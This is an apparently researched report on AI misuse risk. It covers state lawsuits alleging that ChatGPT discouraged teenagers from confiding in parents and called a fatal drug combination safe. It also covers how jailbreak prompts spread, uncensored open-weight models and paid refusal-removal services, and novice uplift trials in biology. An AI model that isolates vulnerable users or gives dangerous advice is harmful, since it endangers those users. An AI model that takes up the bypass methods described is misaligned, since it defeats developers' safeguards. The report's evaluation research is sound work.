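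### What the states allege about ChatGPT

The lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about users whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of testing its models too little before release.

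*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI won users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

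In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint describes how 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

In a statement reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. It said no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules.

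OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, and all of the alleged incidents may have happened before then, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That timing may help OpenAI's case, but the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they do.

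Lawyers choose the worst cases they can find, so the complaints are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT fails. The complaints are more useful for deciding what to test. A teenager who asks whether two drugs are safe together can get a fatal answer without a jailbreak, and a tester who thinks only about adversarial users might never ask that question.

### How developers test for these users

The methods differ mainly in how closely they represent the app's real users. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from three of them for an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

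| Method | Mental health emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic: fall in bad answers since the August version | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians: fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated tests: acceptable answers, previous GPT-5 to new | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

All three methods found improvements of different sizes. In the automated mental health test, bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of almost 90%, while clinicians found a drop of about 40%. Part of the difference may be because the clinicians used an older model as their baseline. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and track its performance, so the automated scores may partly measure how well the model learned the guides.

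The clinicians are a more independent check, but not a fully independent one, because some of them wrote model answers as well as rating responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. They reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two people labeling answers good or bad at random, with even odds, would agree half the time. Because the experts disagreed this often, a 97% score can't mean that 97% of the answers were good care.

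Analysis of real traffic comes closest to representing the app's users. However, OpenAI reports only the percentage fall in bad answers, not the starting rate, so no one else can work out how many people still get them. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If those rates applied to the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 42,000 of them would still get bad answers each week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

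Developers also can't collect traffic from a new model before its release, although they can replay old conversations to it. Using traffic raises privacy concerns too, because it consists of private chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The people whose chats would be most useful for these tests are probably among those who would be harmed most if their chats were exposed.

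Simulated users avoid the privacy problem. A developer instructs a second language model to play a user, such as a lonely 15-year-old who gradually reveals that she has stopped eating, and has it talk to the model under test for a hundred turns or more. A human or automated grader then reads the whole conversation. The developer can run thousands of these conversations before release, varying the user's age, mood or persistence, without putting anyone at risk. Researchers recruit real novices for uplift trials, but they could not ethically recruit real people in crisis for tests like these.

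Simulated users may not behave like real ones. A model playing a suicidal teenager may announce the crisis too clearly, write in tidy sentences and stick to the subject, while a real teenager might joke about it, change the subject to homework and return to it three weeks later. If simulated users give stronger hints than real users, the model under test will look safer than it is. A simulator built from the same model may also share its blind spots. Developers could check for these problems by comparing simulated and real conversations, for example on how many messages pass before the first sign of danger, and publishing the differences.

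OpenAI tests its models in long conversations, using scenarios based on real conversations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. It reports that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. That is encouraging for such hard cases, but a failure rate just under 5% in conversations about self-harm would still be serious if many real conversations were as hard.

Age prediction, by contrast, changes which version of the product a person gets. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to Florida, in which the company said it had built a tool to predict users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it isn't confident about. This is a sensible default, since treating an adult as a child usually does less harm than the reverse. But the tool will still mistake some children for adults.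 If 5% of 800 million users were minors and it misjudged one in ten of them, 4 million children would be using the adult version. An evaluator who tested teenage users only on the teenage version would miss these children.

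## How does one expert's bypass reach people without skill?

Most app users could not find a strong jailbreak or retrain a model, but they can copy the work of someone who has. AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to find one jailbreak, but anyone they gave it to could have pasted it into a chat window in seconds. The provider of a hosted model can block a copied prompt, but once someone has uncensored an open-weight model, others can copy the whole model and nobody can recall it.

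### How jailbreak prompts spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreak sharing during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, and these came from 803 accounts.

Most of these people were probably amateurs, since 79% of the accounts shared only one jailbreak. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. The busiest posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. Together, the 28 accounts contributed roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the total.

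The researchers grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 clusters. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in each of these small clusters came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. In the 11 largest clusters, they came from an average of 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days, perhaps because people copy and adapt the prompts that work. These durations measure how long people kept posting similar prompts, not how long each prompt kept working.

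New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its authors had asked others not to post it publicly. Authors who want a jailbreak to keep working have a reason to withhold it from the beginners who could use it most easily.

Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts from the largest clusters. Five succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But rewording parts of the most effective ones raised the success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. So a beginner who pasted in an old prompt might have failed where someone who could adapt it would have succeeded.

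Copied prompts may be less reliable now. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025, rewrote each in 71 ways, and tried them on nine commercial models. About 2% of attempts succeeded, from 0.6% on the most resistant model to 4.1% on the least resistant. Few of the rewriting methods worked well on more than one company's models.

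Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent, so the 2% figure is rough. It also can't be compared directly with the 2023 results, because Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the most popular families. A low average may not stop a persistent user. If a beginner tried 50 prompts and each had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked, unless the provider noticed the attempts and closed the account.

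Neither team measured how quickly providers block a jailbreak once they learn of it. Anthropic took 19 days to bring back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier, but few jailbreaks get a model switched off worldwide, so this is a poor guide to how long ordinary patches take.

Many ordinary users try to get around refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% said they had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give. Fun, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information were about equally common reasons. One person tried because they were writing a book with a gory scene. The survey counted any deliberate attempt, so it does not show how many people want dangerous help. It also had no question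 about whether people had copied somebody else's jailbreak.

### Does a copied jailbreak give good answers?

A jailbroken model may answer a question but answer it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Few people can grade instructions for a weapon, so the researchers made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the originals. The jailbroken models' accuracy counts only the questions they did not refuse.

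Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. One jailbreak cut its accuracy by about 91%, which would leave it right about 8% of the time, while other jailbreaks barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success at getting past refusals did not predict the quality of the answers. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its calculation in detail but gave 7 when the answer was 20. A novice given a laboratory protocol would have no answer key to reveal a mistake like this.

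Jailbreaks reduce capability less in the strongest recent models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort.

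Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, and stronger models are better at reading codes. That may explain why Nikolić and colleagues, who used different jailbreaks, found no such advantage for larger models. They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 rather than models of different generations.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more when a question needed reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on a test of biology knowledge and 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on an agentic task. A copied jailbreak may therefore be more useful for looking up facts than for running a long project.

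Zhu and colleagues' averages probably understate the tax for a beginner. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a patient and experienced user might. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also failed to get past Anthropic's current filters, so a beginner who copied one would usually get no answer.

One attack got past Anthropic's filters 92–100% of the time on 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Finding it required an automated search, which the researchers associate with well-resourced attackers. But a single search produced 135 variants, and the researchers could pick one at random for each new question. If somebody published working variants, beginners could use them, without repeating the search, until Anthropic updated its filters.

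### Uncensored models for download

People can find uncensored models ready-made, and these models need no jailbreak. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. People other than the models' creators had made most of the copies, so that the models could run on ordinary computers.

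Usually one person removes a model's refusals and another repackages the result. At least 1,055 accounts removed refusals and at least 1,011 repackaged the results, but only 24% of those that removed refusals did both. The largest repackager takes requests from the public, so a beginner can ask for a model in a format that suits a laptop.

Removing the refusals has also become easier. According to 10a Labs, it required working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a developer released a free tool that does it with one command. The average number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. People who alter weights are in the fourth of Zhang's five tiers of AI skill, but someone who runs this tool may lack the skill that tier implies.

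*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. This doesn't mean the number had fallen since March, because 10a Labs' March count also used keyword searches and followed known producers. 10a Labs then had an AI model classify the results, but didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. Neither count shows how many people downloaded the models, and many entries are copies of the same model.

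Models labeled "uncensored" don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which they complied with 74.1% of them. More recent models may comply more often. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3 and found that the modified model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same creator still offered an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 and, to users who accepted certain conditions, another uncensored GLM-5.3. Other accounts also offered models marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

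The policy depends on a model's purpose, which is hard to tell when someone has only removed its refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the one-command tool, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could do the work themselves but objected to distributing the results to everyone. His objection is stronger for beginners, because they gain the most from a finished copy.

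Deleting the originals would not remove the copies. 10a Labs considers the repackagers a better target, since three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Copies already downloaded remain, but beginners may no longer find them easily.

### A test of help for terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism included two uncensored models in a 2026 pilot study of how readily AI helps with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. Testers sent each prompt as a single text message, without a jailbreak or a second attempt. They varied whether the user wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

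The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and about a third gave real help beyond what a web search provides. In 15% of cases, the model warned about the request and then answered it.

Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content stayed the same. A beginner may therefore get further with a simple lie than with a copied jailbreak, at least on models with weak safeguards. Compliance also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of requests on explosives but complying with roughly two-thirds of those on avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

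The pilot is better evidence of how often the models complied than of how much they would help a real attacker. If the answers were spread evenly, each uncensored model's score depends on only about 90 of them, and two models can't represent thousands. Tech Against Terrorism describes its figures as lower bounds because its testers stopped after one attempt. That is reasonable for compliance, but a model that complies with every request can still give wrong instructions, and nobody in the pilot tried to carry any out.

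### Paying somebody else to run the model

Beginners without a suitable computer can pay for access to an uncensored model. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service launched in September 2026. The company's page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a version of GLM-5.3 through an API and lists security testing and defence work among its uses. The open-weight model is then hosted again, by a provider that could monitor and ban customers but sells the model for its lack of refusals.

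Legitimate services can also supply criminal ones. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer. 10a Labs found 77 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used this model or Venice's API. At least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. About 110 projects mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by chatting with a bot.

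The hacking tools 10a Labs examined were ordinary programs that added instructions, tools and an interface to existing uncensored models, so a criminal brand name doesn't imply a specially trained model. One developer's "hacker" chatbot and malware generator both ran on a version of Mixtral, a model from 2023. People who use these tools may get much weaker technical help than people who ask a current consumer app legitimate questions.

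Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 that other criminal services had used jailbreaks on hosted models. These services can sell access to a stronger model, but they may stop working when the provider blocks the jailbreak or closes the account.

Buyers also risk fraud. A seller can rename an old model, exaggerate its abilities or disappear with the money, and customers who pay because they lack skill will have trouble spotting the fraud. 10a Labs counted the applications developers offer but didn't test how well they worked, so its figures don't measure what customers receive.

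### How long each bypass lasts

| | Copied jailbreak | Downloaded uncensored model | Paid uncensored service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a beginner needs | An account and a prompt that still works | A computer that can run the model | An account and a subscription or fee |
| Models available | Hosted models, including the newest | Open-weight models, often small ones | Open-weight models, including large ones |
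| Who can stop its use | The provider | Nobody, once the user has a copy | The service or the companies it depends on |
| How it wears out | The provider patches it | It falls behind newer models | The service closes or fails to update its models |

A patch can stop a jailbreak for every user at once. An uncensored model keeps all the ability it had when it was downloaded, but loses its advantage as other models improve. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. Stokel-Walker reports that a year later George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models".

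An old model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find and use better models themselves, but a correct protocol for growing a pathogen doesn't become outdated in the same way. Users can also replace an old uncensored model with a new one. By November 2026, people had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 on Hugging Face.

### What is still hard for a novice

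Hardware is mainly a problem for people who want to run the largest models themselves. About 41% of the uncensored entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which many laptops can run. But smaller models usually know less, as Dombrowski and colleagues' biology tests showed. A jailbreak or a paid service avoids the hardware problem, but only while it works.

Using someone else's bypass doesn't give a person knowledge of the subject. Someone with no laboratory training can get an answer, but he may not know which question to ask next, which steps the model left out or why an experiment failed. He could ask the model, and a capable one might help him a great deal. But he would have to keep a copied jailbreak working through a long conversation, and if he uses a small uncensored model instead, its training may not have covered what he asks about.

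A novice would find it hardest to tell whether an answer is right. Nikolić and colleagues showed that a jailbroken model can give detailed reasons for a wrong answer. An uncensored model may also answer confidently where a refusal would have stopped him. The people who share jailbreaks can't help much with this. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under shared jailbreaks were often about whether the prompt worked. Commenters can easily see that the model answered, but they would need training in microbiology to judge whether the protocol was sound.

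## How do evaluations stand in for real users?

An evaluator can give real novices a model and a task to find out what they could do with a safeguard bypass that someone else developed. Trials like this are slow and expensive, so evaluators more often test the model itself and infer what a user could do with it.

### Three methods and the users they assume

Zhang describes three main ways of testing for misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

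In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out a task without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Testers usually try hard to get a high score by giving the model tools, refining their prompts or using a version that doesn't refuse requests. Anthropic tests several versions of each model and reports the best result. The score then represents a user who uses the model's full abilities and follows its advice perfectly. Few people do both, so the score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what a particular person would achieve with it.

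Automated tests were reassuring while models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, according to METR (2026). Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones. A high score can't rule out that a model would give a novice dangerous help, but it also doesn't show that the novice could use that help.

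In expert red-teaming, specialists act as people trying to misuse a model. For its restricted model Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

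Expert red-teamers represent a misuser who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Yet Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with only a basic technical background. The experts' comments suggest this inference could underestimate or overestimate how much the model would help a novice. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, so a novice might gain more than they did. But one warned that the model may seem more helpful outside people's own field because they can't spot its errors there. Another said the model had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure, which a novice might have followed.

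Only an uplift trial includes the kind of person the evaluator is worried about, or someone similar. The result depends on both the model and the participants' ability to use it.

### Who took part in the trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices worked on a computer. (A different Zhang wrote the taxonomy.) *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. Developers have publicly reported fewer trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other companies. Anthropic has since run trials with biologists who have doctoral training.

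| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and computing tasks (Scale AI and others) | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | On |
| Laboratory work (Active Site) | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Safety classifiers off |
| Plan for acquiring a biological weapon (Anthropic, 2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Up to two days | Removed |
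| Written protocol for recovering a virus (Anthropic, 2026) | 28 biologists with doctoral training | 16 hours | Removed |

"Novice" meant different things in the two largest trials. In the Scale AI trial, novices were people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. The Active Site trial accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Half came from biological fields, and 81% were undergraduates. A biology student could therefore count as a novice in either trial despite knowing far more than the man with no laboratory training.

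### Results on written tasks

In the Scale AI trial, accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% with internet search alone to over 17% with models. The published figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

The ten participants from outside science did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models, so differences in ability between people could not explain the gap. But ten people can't represent novices in general, and some participants in the trial had experience testing or prompting language models.

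On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. They represent a specialist who has to answer quickly, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a model can replace a virologist.

The novices often did worse than the models they used. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. When novices with models said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. An automated test of those models would have overestimated what these users could do with them.

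The reverse happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants found some of the questions online, which may have raised the novices' score, although the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

About 90% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is good evidence that mid-2025 safeguards rarely hindered questions like these. It is weaker evidence about explicit requests for a weapon, because many test questions probably looked like ordinary laboratory problems.

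### Results in the laboratory

Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a safe stand-in that can't replicate by itself and that scientists generally consider simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

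Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They all had four hours of training in using language models before Active Site divided them into groups.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

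The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore much better evidence that the effect isn't very large than that there is no effect.

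An earlier trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also had people without laboratory experience do bench work, but it was too small to produce statistically significant results.

### Hands or advice?

One explanation for Active Site's result is that models can't teach practical laboratory skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos let them watch somebody do the work.

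Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, give more weight to bad advice as an explanation. They re-examined one of the core tasks, in which participants chose DNA fragments from a collection and joined them. Choosing the fragments takes no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many people had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. The researchers found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

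The 29 may also have been the most careful participants, so the others might have failed at the bench anyway. A notebook that records the wrong fragment doesn't show whether the model recommended it or the participant misunderstood, but the transcripts do show that models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

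Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak), SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. More than half of the novices without models completed Active Site's cell culture task, which gives this argument some support. But very few participants completed all three tasks, which counts against applying the argument to harder work.

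### Trials by a developer

In Anthropic's 2026 trial, biologists tried to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, but none succeeded. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0, so the biologists added little or nothing to what it could do without them.

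The task concerns known biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for these refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but the participants were biologists with doctoral training. If they couldn't write a working protocol with the model's help, a novice probably couldn't either, so the trial gives a cautious upper limit on what a novice could do. It doesn't measure how much a novice would gain, and it would become less useful if the biologists started to succeed, because Anthropic would then need to know whether the model or their training was responsible.

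In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed, but specialists could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. A doctorate in biology is therefore a poor substitute for expertise in the specific threat, and a trial that recruits "experts" should specify what they are expert in.

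### A trial in cybersecurity

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) tests whether language models help people fix software flaws. Its researchers recruit freelance developers through Upwork, with a target of 60, and have each work both with and without a model. They exclude anyone who fails both training exercises. They chose general developers over security experts to study people who may lack formal security training.

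The study has no expert group, so it can't show whether experts would gain more than its participants. It also concerns defence, and a developer who repairs a flaw with a model's help may still be unable to break into a network, because finding a way in and staying hidden require other skills.

### Why the trials disagree

The tasks probably explain more of the gap between the two largest trials than the age of the models does, as both trials used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A participant in the Scale AI trial could score a point by choosing the right answer, but in the laboratory the same person would have had to work out what to ask, follow the answer for days and notice when something went wrong.

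Evaluators don't yet know how well benchmark scores predict real laboratory ability. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million for research on how the two are related, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

Prior knowledge also affects how much uplift a trial finds. In one set of tasks in the Scale AI trial, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method. People without models scored 58% and people with models scored 53%, so the usual advantage of having a model disappeared. This suggests that a model helps less when someone already has the key source, though the result is less certain because those tasks also lacked part of the instructions and models sometimes refused.

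Skill with AI is harder to assess. About 40% of Active Site's model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of failing cells might have helped the model find the problem. Yet in cell culture, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful. Four hours of training may have been too little to make anyone skilled, or better prompting might not have fixed the models' errors. A trial that gave one group a month of training could help distinguish these explanations.

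The age of the tested model matters more when a developer relies on an old trial to judge a new model. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR, which helped to run the trial, suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster automated tests still predict what people can do. Its proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse, so it excludes open weights.

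METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

### Do paid volunteers resemble people who would do harm?

Most participants in the Scale AI trial's written tasks were staff paid by the hour regardless of how well they did. Active Site also paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Someone planning an attack may care much more about succeeding. An attacker can also work at night, ask an acquaintance for help, practise for a year or abandon a difficult plan for an easier one. Active Site's participants could do none of these things, and the rules barred them from studying the subject outside their sessions or contacting anyone for help.

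In other ways, volunteers have an advantage over real attackers. Active Site's participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide their work. They were also unusually reliable, attending an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A real attacker might give up after a few failed experiments or be too disorganised to start.

These differences make the success rates a poor guide to how often attackers would succeed. The model's effect, measured by comparing similar people with and without it, may apply better to attackers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on participants' reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of AI. But they could check this only for cell culture, and they couldn't check whether motivation mattered. Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists, but they could offer some participants a large payment for success and see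 whether the model helps them more than it helps the others.

The average may also be the wrong result to look at, because the danger may come from rare people like the nine of 153 novices who completed all three core tasks. A model that didn't help most users but doubled the success rate of the most capable few could be dangerous without changing the average much. Detecting that would take a much larger trial, or one that recruited only people who had already done well on a screening task.

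Even an accurate estimate of uplift would not translate directly into an estimate of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast reflects judgement rather than data on outbreaks, but it is consistent with the fact that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

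The trials provide the least evidence about teams of experts. METR expects trials of such teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score novel research. Studying dangerous research also requires closer supervision.

### How an automated test describes a user

An automated test has no participants, but its settings still describe somebody. The number of attempts is one such setting. Testers often report "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

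pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 2% chance per attempt, a model would solve about 10% of tasks in five attempts and 87% in a hundred.

A large k is realistic only for users who have the patience and money for many attempts and can recognise a successful one. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so a hundred attempts may be realistic where nobody is watching. A novice with a hundred laboratory protocols would have to test each one at the bench. For biology, pass@1 may therefore represent novices better, with larger values of k used for people who can spot the good answer.

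The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, and so how long it can work. AISI found that larger budgets go with higher success on cyber tasks, and Zhang concludes that earlier tests underestimated attackers because their budgets were too small. In one of Anthropic's tests of biological design, each model had a million tokens, two hours of tool use and a graphics processor. Zhang lists the output price of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, as $3 per million tokens in April 2026. At that price, somebody with just under $1,000, the limit of Zhang's lowest money tier, could buy more than 300 times as many tokens as Anthropic's test allowed. A test with a small budget may therefore represent a user who gives up early rather than one who can't afford more tokens.

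The tools a model has in a test also help define the user it represents. A model with web search and a command line represents a user who can connect them or has a product that does. App testers should normally use the app's own tools. For open weights, tools that somebody might build next year also matter, because the weights will still be available. METR notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a test on release day may miss them.

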